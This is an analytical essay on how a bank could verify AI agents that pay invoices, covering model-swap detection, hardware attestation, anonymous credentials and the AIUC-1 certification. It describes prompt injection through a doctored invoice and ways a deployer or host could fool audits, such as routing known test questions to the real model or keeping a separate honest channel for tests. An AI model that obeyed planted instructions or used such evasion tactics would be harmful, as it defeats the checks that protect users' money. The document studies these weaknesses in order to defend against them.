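Identification is the smaller obstacle. Someone with a web address can publish a key for Web Bot Auth, and a free automated issuer like Let's Encrypt could provide certificates. A bank already knows who its customer is, so it could let the bookkeeper register her agent's key the way Mercury lets customers register network addresses.

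Evidence about the model costs more. The $2,000 security test in the earlier example added $0.02 to each of the deployer's requests. If the bookkeeper ran her own agent and paid 50 invoices a year, the same test would add $40 to each payment in the first year. She could split the cost with other people who use the same open-weight model and scaffold, and if 1,000 people shared it, each would pay $2. But the result would no longer apply to anyone who changed the scaffold, and many people run their own agents so that they can change them.

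A bank should therefore have a way to accept requests from agents without test results, such as setting a lower payment limit or asking the customer to confirm each new payee. This takes the bookkeeper some time, but she can keep her agent.

### Surveillance and anonymous credentials

If every agent carries a permanent identifier, companies can combine records of what its user does at a bank, a shop and a clinic. Biometric Update notes this risk for identifiers that persist across services. The strictest level of Trusted Agent Delegation uses such identifiers. Evidence about the system can also help identify people. Suppose agents disclose which of 10 models, 20 scaffold versions and 5 sets of permissions they use. There are 1,000 combinations, so if 5,000 agents visit a shop, each combination covers five agents on average. Some combinations will cover only one agent, which the shop can recognise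 when it returns.

Anonymous credentials let someone prove a fact without revealing who they are. One method is the blind signature, in which an issuer signs a token without seeing it. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but small ones show how it works. Suppose the issuer's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. "Remainder" below means what is left after dividing by 33.

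1. The agent's software picks a token, 5, and a secret number, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, and sends the issuer the remainder, 7.
2. The issuer checks that the agent qualifies. It raises 7 to the power of its private key, 7, and returns the remainder, 28.
3. The software divides 28 by its secret number and gets 14, which is the issuer's signature on the token.
4. The agent shows a shop the token, 5, and the signature, 14. The shop calculates 14³ = 2,744 and finds the remainder, 5. This matches the token, so the signature is valid.

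The method works because the private key undoes the public one. For a token *m*, a secret number *r*, a public key *e* and a private key *d*, the issuer returns (*m* × *r*ᵉ)ᵈ, which has the same remainder as *m*ᵈ × *r*. Dividing by *r* leaves *m*ᵈ, the signature. The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, so it cannot link the token used at the shop to the agent that requested it. The shop has to keep a list of used tokens so that nobody can use one twice.

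An issuer could give such tokens to agents that had passed a security test. The shop would learn that the agent had passed, but not its model, scaffold or user. Cloudflare's post also mentions MOLE, an emerging protocol that would let websites limit request rates without identifiers for individual users.

A shop cannot report an abusive user whom it cannot identify, and an issuer cannot easily withdraw an anonymous token it does not recognise, though short expiry dates reduce the second problem. Anonymous tokens suit activities like comparing prices, where an agent can do little harm. They are less useful for the bookkeeper's payments, because her bank has to know whose money it is moving. The bank still doesn't need an identifier that other companies can recognise, so a separate identifier for each service would protect her privacy better than a shared one.

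### Who keeps the list

If thousands of services accept only approved deployers, whoever approves the deployers becomes powerful. Cloudflare is well placed for this role because it protects the websites, keeps a directory of agents and helps write the standard. It recommends that most websites allow the agents it has verified, and it plans to require more evidence from deployers seeking that status. Tools for Humanity, its partner in Trusted Agent Delegation, sells a credential that would satisfy the framework's strictest level. Both companies could gain from the proposal's success, though that doesn't make it a bad proposal.

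Under Web Bot Auth, each deployer publishes its own key and any service can check the signature without asking Cloudflare, so the protocol does not require a central list. Services could use several competing lists, or keep their own. In practice, a small shop will probably accept whatever its security company recommends, much as it does with spam filters. A deployer that Cloudflare rejected could then lose access to many websites at once, so it would need published criteria, reasons for the decision and a way to appeal.

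Introducing requirements about the model now would add to this concentration. A rule requiring published third-party test results would probably exclude most agents, judging by the 2025 index. The remaining companies would have less competition, and users would have to trust them with their passwords and purchases. A service that wants such evidence could start by requiring it for one or two high-risk actions and accept results from any competent tester, including tests paid for by the deployer's customers or competitors.

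## Proving which model is running: hardware attestation between organisations

A bank that wants to rely on a test of one model has to check that the agent runs on that model, and a signed request cannot prove this. Researchers have tried comparing a model's answers with known ones, and having computer hardware report what it has loaded.

### Hosts that run a different model

Most of the evidence about swapped models concerns companies that host models and sell access to them. A host can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. This could affect the bookkeeper even if her deployer is honest, because the deployer may buy access from such a host.

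In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared a set of texts from a host with a set generated from the developer's published weights. Their test measures the difference between similarity within each set and similarity between the sets, then repeats the measurement many times with the texts shuffled between the sets. If the original difference is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the two sets probably have different sources. The test flagged 11 of 31 endpoints (addresses where a host offers one model) that claimed to serve Meta's Llama models. A flag does not prove that the host swapped the model, because compressing the model or adding a system prompt can also change its output.

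Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a host can hide a model swap in several ways. Text classifiers trying to tell a model from a compressed version of itself were right only about half the time. The 2024 test did no better than chance if the host used the compressed version for a fifth of requests. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

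Two audits from 2026 suggest that the problem varies greatly between markets. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. Of 24 endpoints tested from three sellers, 11 (46 percent) gave answers that matched a different model from the one advertised. Two sellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Even a correct match doesn't guarantee the same performance. All three sellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but it answered only about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent for Google's own service.

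*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) found far fewer problems on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts. It identifies models by their one-word answers to questions such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same few answers, but a model that gives an unusual one, such as "petrichor" instead of "lavender", tends to repeat it. Forty answers identified the right model out of 94 in 92.5 percent of cases. Of 96 endpoints, 92 matched the advertised model. One of the other four served Google's Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick, one matched the advertised model with its reasoning turned off, and Parikh could not explain the remaining two. The audit cost $7.20.

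The method can also suggest where a model came from. Writer, which sells a model called Palmyra X5, has not named the model's base. Palmyra X5 and a Qwen model each gave answers closest to the other's. Parikh notes that this does not prove one derives from the other. A code host could have run the same check on Composer 2, but a match would only have been a reason to ask Cursor where the model came from.

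A swap is harder to find if the host makes it for only some requests. The company TokenRhythm Technologies designed *API-TAIL* (2026) for this case. The auditor runs the claimed model on its own computer and scores how surprising each of the host's replies is:

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) ÷ √Σ*σ*²

Here *s* is how unlikely each word fragment is under the claimed model, *H* is the expected value of *s* at that point, and *σ*² is its variance. An honest host with unusual settings shifts the scores of all its replies, so the auditor adjusts for that before counting the replies that still score above 3. With 200 requests, the test caught a host that swapped 10 percent of replies at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It wrongly flagged each of the 26 honest endpoints at most 7 percent of the time. In one setting it caught nothing, because the test never flagged an earlier release of the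 same model served from the developer's own platform. It caught that release 69 percent of the time when another host served it. The test also needs the claimed model's weights, so it cannot check a closed model.

When few hosts swap models, a large share of even a good test's flags can be wrong. In a controlled trial by Zhang and colleagues, their fingerprint test flagged 3 percent of honest endpoints and missed 5 percent of swaps. At those rates, if 4 hosts in 100 swap models, the test would correctly flag about 3.8 of them and wrongly flag about 2.9 honest ones, so 43 percent of its flags would be wrong. If 46 in 100 swap models, only about 4 percent of its flags would be wrong. A single flag is therefore a reason to investigate further but isn't enough to refuse a deployer.

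A bank can't easily use any of these tests on an agent. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outside auditors usually see only a fixed interface. The bank sees even less, because an instruction to pay 500 dollars looks the same whichever model produced it. If the deployer set up a separate channel for test questions, it could answer them with the expensive model and keep using the cheap one for payments.

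### Agent Trust Infrastructure

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose that the organisation running an agent should report what the agent is running each time it contacts another organisation. They start from four requirements:

1. Another organisation can verify an agent's identifier without earlier contact.
2. Organisations can trust one another's agents without a common authority above them.
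3. Someone can check the model and system prompt that are actually running.
4. Every action can be traced to the agent and model that took it.

Their threat model includes outsiders with no credentials, stolen and expired certificates, replayed requests, prompt injection and colluding agents. It also includes somebody replacing the model behind an agent or altering its system prompt. An identity check cannot catch either change, because the agent keeps the same key and certificate.

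In the bookkeeper's case, the deployer and the bank would each run a certificate authority and exchange public keys. The deployer's authority would issue the agent a token listing its approved model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt. Each payment request would carry a signed report of the current setup, and the bank's software would compare the report with the token. Other parts of the system would check each action against simple rules and keep a signed log.

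Nguyen and Husain tested the checks in a simulation, using 14 attacks on agents built on five models. They ran each attack up to 75 times, and a panel of five AI models judged whether it had failed.

| Attack | Stopped with no defence | Stopped with the checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Model replaced | 0% | 100% |
| System prompt altered | 27% | 100% |
| Tool replaced | 79% | 100% |
| Old request sent again | 15% | 75% |
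| Instructions hidden in data | 51% | 52% |
| Average of all 14 | 43% | 84% |

In the first row, the substitute, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did the work, so nobody would have noticed anything wrong. This is why the problem needs a check outside the model. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, and agents completed ordinary tasks about as often with them as without.

The 100 percent figures are less impressive than they look. The checks ran in the same program as the agents and compared the reported setup with the approved one, and nobody tried to falsify the report. The released software relies on the deployer's computer to report its setup accurately, so it could catch an employee who changed the model without permission, but not a deployer that changed both the model and the report. In the simulation, the receiving organisation checked its own agent. The released version checks the caller's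 agent, but Nguyen and Husain did not use it for the measurements. Four of the five judges were also among the models under test.

The deployer's authority decides which model is "approved", so the deployer could approve the cheap model and truthfully report it as approved. The bank would need its own list of acceptable models.

Hidden instructions succeeded about as often with the checks as without them. Nguyen and Husain expected this, because a correct model can still obey an instruction hidden in an invoice. But results differed sharply between models, as two of the five never resisted the attack and another resisted it 93 percent of the time. Each model had only about 15 trials, but a gap that large suggests that a reliable report of which model is running would be useful to a bank.

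### How hardware can make the report

Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software is running on it. The statement usually comes from a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the problem attestation is meant to solve, that an agent can have valid credentials and still run a compromised model.

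A payment might go like this:

1. The deployer starts its agent software in an enclave. The hardware calculates a hash of the software as it loads, and the software calculates a hash of the model files. These hashes are the measurements.
2. The software creates a key pair, and the private key stays in the enclave.
3. The agent asks to pay the invoice, and the bank replies with a random number that it has never used before.
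4. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurements, the random number, the new public key and a hash of the payment instruction. It signs with a key that traces back to the hardware's manufacturer or the cloud company.
5. The bank checks the signature, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with its list of approved values.
6. If everything matches, the bank accepts the payment, which the software has signed with the enclave's private key.

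Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a version of this for agents in Amazon's enclaves to prove that a safety filter had run. They altered the filter's code 10 times, and the signed statement and the agent's reply 100 times each, and the verification detected every change.

A match shows that the files are the ones on the bank's list, but not that they are safe. Jin and colleagues warn against presenting their proof as a proof of safety. One of their filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54 percent of the unsafe content in their test, and a proof that it had run would look the same whether or not it had caught anything.

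The statement also doesn't cover work that the software passes to a model elsewhere. In the same experiment, the agent's software ran in the enclave but called GPT-5.1 through an outside service. The bank could have learned from the published code which service the agent contacted, but the hardware had not measured the model. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, describe this arrangement as the default for capable agents, with the agent's software on the operator's computers and the model on the vendor's. The bank would then need two statements, one from the deployer and one from the company that hosts the model. It would also have to know what the deployer's software does, since a hash identifies a program without showing what it does. If the deployer keeps its scaffold private, an auditor would need to read the code.

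Measuring the model files also misses any text that the host adds to each request. When Parikh sent Grok 4.7 a one-line question, he was billed for 1,247 input tokens (word fragments), compared with 12 for GPT-4o. He could not see the extra text or tell whether the developer or OpenRouter had added it. If that text affected how the model treats instructions in documents, a test run without it might not apply to the hosted model.

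Two other approaches try to get closer to what the agent does. *AI Identity* (2026) describes SVIP, which uses a model's internal activity to produce a signal linking a particular output to that model. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting whether an agent's actions stay within limits drawn from its authorised job. The proposal is meant for supercomputers, but a bank could use a similar rule, such as "pay only suppliers already on the list". That rule would stop the doctored invoice, which verifying the model files would not do.

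### Who publishes the approved values

For an open-weight model, the bank can build its list of approved values by downloading the files and calculating the hash, as anyone can. But a host that compresses the model to save memory gets a different hash, even if it discloses this. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) separates claims about the exact weights, a named variant and a family of models. A hash supports only a claim about the exact weights, so the bank would have to list the hash of every version it accepts.

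Only the developer has the files of a closed model. OpenAI could publish a hash for each version of GPT-5.6 Sol without revealing anything useful about its weights. The bank would have to trust OpenAI that the hash belongs to that model, but this is probably acceptable, because the bank mainly needs to connect the running model with test results. An auditor with access to the files could publish the hash instead. The EU's documentation form already has a field for such a hash, but only officials can see it. Regulators could in principle confirm a hash to a bank, though the form doesn't require them to.

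Publishing a hash would accomplish little unless the developer also ran its models on hardware that can produce attestation statements and passed those statements on to customers. Cai and colleagues regard providers' willingness as the main barrier. Until developers provide these statements, outsiders can only compare behaviour. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) does this for 16 models, using 1,000 answers to each test question as a reference, collected in most cases from the developer's official service.

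Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body place a distinctive string, such as an odd reference code, in something the agent will read, then ask the vendor to search its logs for that string within a narrow window of time. They designed this to find the account behind a harmful agent after incidents such as the Hugging Face breach. A bank could use the same method to check whether its reply to the bookkeeper's agent had reached the model the deployer named. Each check would need the vendor's cooperation, so the method seems better suited to investigations than to routine payments.

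### Attaching a test result to the model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to link a safety test to the model that was tested. The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, which runs the test. The hardware then signs a statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and the enclave publishes the statement in a public log. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave checks that the loaded model has the same hash. Each answer comes with a statement that links the model, the question, the answer and the test result.

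Hardware attestation could stop a deployer from paying for a test of an expensive model and then answering with a cheap one. It could also let an auditor run a secret test on a closed model. For example, CAISI could run HijackEval without showing the developer the questions, and the developer would not have to hand over its weights.

The prototype used three general tests, of knowledge, summarising and toxic replies, but no test of hijacking. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, because the enclave had too little memory for a larger one. That version scored 51.4 percent on the knowledge test, while a less compressed version scored 58.9 percent on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). The design lets a developer prove that a compressed model came from the full one and present its result as an approximation of the full model's. This is risky for a bank, because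 compression could also change how often the model follows planted instructions.

The prototype cost $5.80 to process 100,000 tokens in the enclave, compared with $0.12 on the GPU. A bank that wanted 3,000 hijacking trials of 2,000 tokens each would pay about $348 instead of $7, and the trials would take one machine 38 days instead of 8 hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves that work with GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times.

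### Formats for the statement

Two organisations also need a common way of writing these statements. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists work on this at the IETF, which published a general architecture in 2023 and a token format, the Entity Attestation Token, in 2025. Two drafts from May 2026 cover how the party that checks a statement should report its conclusion.

| Format | What it covers | Where the AI model appears |
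|---|---|---|
| Entity Attestation Token (2025) | Signed claims about a device or its software | ATI uses the format for its own entries on the model, tools and system prompt |
| The two drafts of May 2026 | The checker's conclusion | The conclusion could be "approved", without the model's name |
| OpenID Connect for Agents (2025 proposal) | Login tokens for agents | Fields for the provider, model and capabilities, which the issuer vouches for |
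| Agent Identity Registry (2026 draft) | A permanent identity tied to a security chip | The chip identifies the device, whatever model it uses |

Hardware evidence can show how an agent's key is protected without showing which model the agent runs. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) sorts agents into five tiers by the hardware that protects their keys, and suggests that a high-security financial service might accept only the top two. A laptop with an ordinary security chip could qualify for the top tier while its agent used the least secure model available. The tiers are useful against someone who creates thousands of fake agents, because each would need its own chip. The paper is an IETF draft that was due to expire on 16 October 2026. Anyone can submit such a draft, so it is not an agreed IETF position.

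Nguyen and Husain list standard fields for AI models as future work. Without such fields, one deployer might report "GPT-5.6 Sol" and another a dated version or a hash, and the bank's software would have to work out whether both meant the same model.

### What the evidence has to withstand

The bank can work out what it needs from the ways a dishonest deployer or a thief could get around the check:

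| Requirement | What happens without it | ATI | *Attestable Audits* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The deployer invents the report | Signed, but the host measures itself | Signed by the hardware |
| Link to this instance | One honest machine vouches for others | The agent's key signs the request | The statement covers each question and answer |
| Freshness | The deployer reuses last month's statement | A new report with each request | A new statement with each answer |
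| Revocation | The bank keeps accepting a model or enclave with a known flaw | Each organisation keeps its own list | Verifiers can reject outdated enclave software |
| Selective disclosure | Competitors learn which model the deployer uses | Few privacy controls | Weights and test data stay private |
| Resistance to stolen keys | A thief signs as the agent | No detection of theft | The hardware's key is designed never to leave it |

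A careless design is most likely to fail on the link to the instance, one of the four conditions for trusting an ID. A deployer could keep one enclave with the approved model only to answer the bank's random numbers, while a cheaper model elsewhere writes the payments. The bank can prevent this by accepting only payments signed with the key in the statement, provided the approved software cannot be made to sign text written outside the enclave.

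In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, the hardware took about a tenth of a second to produce a statement and the recipient took 5 milliseconds to check it, so a bank could ask for a fresh statement with every payment.

Hardware helps prevent key theft because a thief can't copy a key out of a working chip. But a thief who takes over the computer may still be able to make the chip sign things until someone notices. The bank then depends on the key being revoked, and Nguyen and Husain have not measured how long it would take to revoke and replace an agent's key.

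Selective disclosure is possible if someone other than the bank checks the statement. The IETF's architecture separates the machine that makes the statement, the verifier that checks it and the party that relies on the result. Cursor could show the measurements to a verifier, which would tell a code host only that the model was on the approved list. The host and every other service that used the verifier would have to trust it.

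### Cost and hardware flaws

The overhead of attestation depends on what runs in the enclave. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on an NVIDIA H100, a GPU with built-in support for enclaves, and lost less than 3 percent of throughput with 64 simultaneous requests and about 15 percent with one. Jin and colleagues put only the agent software and the call to the filter in the enclave, and found that replies took 25 to 38 percent longer. Their machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for one that could run the agent without an enclave.

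For a deployer with 100,000 requests a month, the difference is about $133, or $0.0013 per request. In the earlier illustration, a bad agent cost the bank $1.10 more per request than a good one. If there is a 4 percent chance that the deployer has swapped a good model for a bad one, the expected extra loss is 0.04 × $1.10, or $0.044 per request. Attestation would be worth the money if it reliably prevented the swap. But the $0.0013 excludes the cost of attesting a large model at the vendor's end, and nobody has published a price for that.

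Attestation also moves the bank's trust from the deployer to the hardware's manufacturer or the cloud company. Schnabl and colleagues mention several published kinds of attack on enclaves. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from signs such as timing, and memory aliasing makes two addresses point to the same memory so that an attacker can get around its protection. An attacker who extracted the signing key from one chip could produce false statements that looked genuine until the manufacturer withdrew the key.

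These flaws matter more here than in many other uses of enclaves, because the deployer, which the bank wants to check, may have the machine in its own building. A rented machine is safer in this respect, since the deployer would need the cloud company's help to tamper with it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that people can choose which statement to trust, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could leak the model's weights or the test data.

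### People without special hardware

Someone who runs an agent at home or in a small office probably doesn't own an H100. The bookkeeper could rent the machine that Jin and colleagues used. Running it all year would cost $1,682, or about $34 for each of her 50 invoices, but running it for only an hour per invoice would cost 19 cents each. The rental would cover her agent's software, but not a sizable model.

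Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, leave enclaves out of their design so it will work on most computers. They combine a hash of the model with a record of the agent's behaviour over time, a cryptographic identity and a named person who is responsible for the agent. They argue that a hash is weak if only an issuer vouches for it, because an attacker who compromised the issuer could get it to approve a different model. The record of behaviour is meant to reveal such a change. But the audits of hosts showed that telling two similar models apart takes many answers, and an agent that pays 50 invoices a year produces few.

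The bookkeeper has less reason than a deployer to lie about her model, since a hijacked payment would come out of her own account. This changes if the bank reimburses her. The bank could therefore accept her statement of which model she uses but reimburse hijacked payments only up to a low limit unless she provides stronger evidence.

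## An audit standard for agents: AIUC-1 and what earlier certificates teach

A bank that cannot test every agent itself could accept a certificate from someone who has tested the agent. At least one such certificate is now on sale, based on an audit standard called AIUC-1. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, writes the standard, tests agents against it and sells insurance for agents that pass.

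### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC launched the standard in 2025. Its founders are Rune Kvist, one of Anthropic's first employees, and Rajiv Dattani, former chief operating officer of METR. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* reports that they have raised about 47 million euros. The audit firm Schellman (2026) says a consortium of more than 60 corporate security leaders developed the standard. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the consortium, lists JP Morgan as a member, so at least one large bank has had a chance to influence the text.

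AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), reproduces the requirements as of July 2026. There are 51, in six groups that cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Several bear on the doctored invoice:

| Requirement | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Adversarial testing (B001) | Have the agent attacked at least quarterly, including by prompt injection |
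| Input monitoring and filtering (B002, B005) | Detect suspicious input and filter it before it reaches the model |
| Tool restrictions (D003) | Limit the agent to approved tools and cap its transactions |
| Tool-call testing (D004) | Hire outside experts to look for unauthorised actions at least every three months |
| Change approval (E004) | Name a person who must approve changes such as a new model |
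| Logging (E015) | Record the agent's inputs, steps and outputs |

Human approval of sensitive actions is an optional extra, so a certified payment agent might still send money without asking anyone.

AIUC runs the technical tests itself and repeats them every quarter. Once a year, an outside firm such as Schellman or the British standards company BSI checks the customer's policies and controls. AIUC then issues the certificate. According to TecnoAndroid, AI systems run the tests and analyse the results, and people make the final check.

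AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) describes how ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and took out the linked insurance. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to accounting firms, announced its certificate in May. Its platform also supports AIUC-1 audits, so one certificate holder's software may help auditors check other holders.

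### The product and the model behind it

AIUC-1 certifies the product. AIUC argues in its submission that assessing the base model alone cannot establish whether a particular deployment is under control. The scaffold can change test results a good deal, so a product certificate suits the bank better than a score for the model alone.

AIUC-1 addresses the base model in only a few places. The company has to examine its model supplier's data handling, security and compliance, and have the developer's own test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Model cards are optional, and nobody has to test the model separately.

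Requirement B003 works against the 2024 proposal. It requires companies to limit what they publish about their models' architecture, training data and performance, because attackers could use that information. A company that follows B003 carefully will leave much of an agent card blank.

The standard is also weak on changes made between tests. E004 requires the company to approve a change of model internally, and gives a 10 percent shift in evaluation scores as an example of a change that needs approval. But if the company switches models the day after a quarterly test, AIUC's next test could be three months away. AIUC recommended to the Financial Stability Board that a new model, system prompt, tool or threat should prompt a reassessment, which would address this weakness.

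### The owners' claims and the independent evidence

Most public information about AIUC-1 comes from AIUC, its auditors and its customers. ElevenLabs claims in its announcement that testing "proved the robustness" of its product, and Fieldguide's quotes Dattani as saying that auditors can now confidently certify agents as safe to deploy. Neither announcement gives the number of attacks that succeeded. The description of a podcast episode with Dattani, *AIUC-1*, presents certification as passing or failing thousands of scans. But the published requirements set no maximum success rate for attacks, and AIUC keeps the detailed evidence items in a separate registry. A bank that sees only the certificate cannot tell whether none of 5,000 attacks succeeded or 200 did.

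No one appears to have compared certified agents with uncertified ones. The most useful outside assessment is *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by Zeltser, a security executive. He considers the audit report useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents, but he points out that the company being audited chooses its auditor and decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. AIUC also accredits the auditors itself, whereas independent bodies accredit the firms that certify companies against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

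AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes harm. That incentive depends on AIUC's share of the losses. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from a certificate and the badly protected agent it certified causes $400,000 in insured losses. If AIUC bears the whole loss, it is $350,000 worse off. If other insurers bear 90 percent, AIUC pays $40,000 and still gains $10,000. AIUC attributes the cover to "leading insurers" in its announcement, so a bank should ask how AIUC and those insurers divide the losses.

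The bank should also check whom the insurance pays and when. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that a lapsed certificate can give an insurer grounds to refuse a claim, as already happens in cyber insurance. A deployer that let its certificate lapse could owe the bank money that its insurer would not pay. The paper favors a performance-based standard, in which the certificate depends on results.

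AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says that certificates should inform an institution's judgment but never replace it. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers can create "correlated false confidence", a risk that would apply to AIUC if most agents held its certificate.

### What the official bodies have published

The bank might prefer a government standard with a number in it, but none seems to exist for hijacking:

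| Publication | What it covers | Maximum attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | How an organisation manages AI risk | None |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile (2025 draft) | Cybersecurity and AI risk | None |
| NIST's guide to adversarial machine learning (2025) | Names and definitions for attacks | None |
| CAISI's evaluations | Test results for particular models | None |
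| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security of AI systems from design to end of life | None apparent |
| ISO 42001 | The management system of a company that uses or makes AI | None |

Zeltser describes the first two as guidance and notes that the framework offers no direct path to certification. NIST also runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, but as of its April 2026 update this was a programme of work, not a finished standard. ETSI, a European standards body, has gone further and set mandatory requirements. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, these apply to organisations that develop, deploy or operate AI systems and closely follow a voluntary British code from January 2025. They cover AI systems in general rather than agents specifically.

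According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an ISO 42001 certificate shows how a company governs its AI systems, not how a particular system behaves. A deployer could hold one and still have an agent that sends money to a thief.

Leaving out the number is reasonable because the acceptable rate depends on what is at stake, but somebody has to choose one before a bank can use the result to decide whether to accept an agent's requests.

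### Payment cards: a standard with a network behind it

Companies that handle card payments cannot easily ignore the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which sets rules for protecting card numbers. Five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, founded the council that maintains it. A shop that accepts cards must comply under its contract with the bank that processes its card payments. The card companies can fine that bank, which can pass the fine on to the shop or stop handling its payments.

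The largest merchants need a formal assessment every year, while many small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. Many also need an approved company to scan their internet-facing systems every three months. A scan generally fails if it finds a flaw that scores 4.0 or more on a common ten-point severity scale.

A card network, or a payment company such as Stripe, could require security tests of agents in contracts that deployers already need. A single bank would have much less power to demand them, since deployers could send their customers elsewhere. Such a requirement could also shut out small deployers, so the card industry's lighter checks for small merchants are worth copying along with its enforcement.

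Enforcing a standard does not keep the evidence current, because a yearly check can miss a weakness that an attacker finds months later. The retailer Target received its certification in September 2013, and thieves stole about 40 million of its customers' card numbers that November and December.

### TRUSTe: a seal that pointed the wrong way

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed on registration and checkout pages. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy. He compared the member lists of TRUSTe and a stricter rival, BBBOnLine, with ratings from the company SiteAdvisor for about half a million of the most visited sites. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each web form to measure the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for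 spyware.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Here, 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites (874 of 516,183) had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones (50 of 13,198). A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

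The result held when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site. It was weaker but still held when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail. BBBOnLine's advantage was not statistically significant, as one would expect with three bad sites.

Edelman's explanation is that TRUSTe relied largely on sites' own statements and on complaints, so untrustworthy sites, which had the most to gain from the seal, could get it easily. TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. The sites it certified also paid it fees of up to $7,999 a year.

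TRUSTe (2006) replied to an earlier version of the study that on average 12 percent of applicants failed to get certified and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without affecting the comparison, because applicants could have been much worse than average to begin with. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor's tests did not match TRUSTe's rules, under which a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. But Edelman was measuring what visitors cared about, and the gap between that and TRUSTe's rules was part of the problem with its certification. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed.

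The seal's record also got worse over time. Judged by their later behaviour, none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. Edelman thinks the reputable early members gave the seal a good name that worse sites could then exploit. So even if AIUC-1's first holders turn out to be safe, the bank could not assume the same of later ones.

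AIUC-1 has an advantage over TRUSTe because AIUC attacks the product itself every quarter. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual recertifications. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, but it built up a backlog and eventually closed its privacy seal to new applicants.

A bank can run Edelman's comparison on its own records. If certified agents cause as many disputed payments per thousand as uncertified ones, the bank should stop giving certified agents better treatment.

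### A complete rule for the bank

The following illustrative rule covers payments between $500 and $4,000 that an agent makes without asking its user. The bank could change any of the figures based on its own fraud records.

| Part | The bank's rule |
|---|---|
| Issuer | A laboratory on the bank's published list that did not help build the agent and does not insure it |
| Test | AgentDojo's Banking setting, in the release the bank names, extended to at least 300 scenarios that the attacker has not practised on |
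| System tested | The deployer's real scaffold, with the same base model, tools and filters, each identified by version or hash |
| Attack budget | All published attacks in the named release, plus an automated search of 1,000 candidates on separate practice scenarios. The issuer then uses the best attack on the 300 |
| Pass mark | At most 8 successes in 300 |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or immediately if the model, scaffold, tools or filters change |
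| Revocation | The bank checks the issuer's list at every payment. If the list is unavailable, the bank treats the evidence as missing |
| Missing, expired or failed evidence | The agent may pay up to $500 a day in total, and only to accounts the customer has paid before. Every other payment waits for confirmation in the bank's own app |

The bank's limit of eight successes in 300 is a rate of 2.7 percent, but the bank requires a true rate below 5 percent. An agent with a true rate of 5 percent would pass only about 3.4 percent of the time. If the limit were nine, it would pass 6.5 percent of the time, too often for the usual 95 percent confidence. The margin accounts only for chance, not for new kinds of attack.

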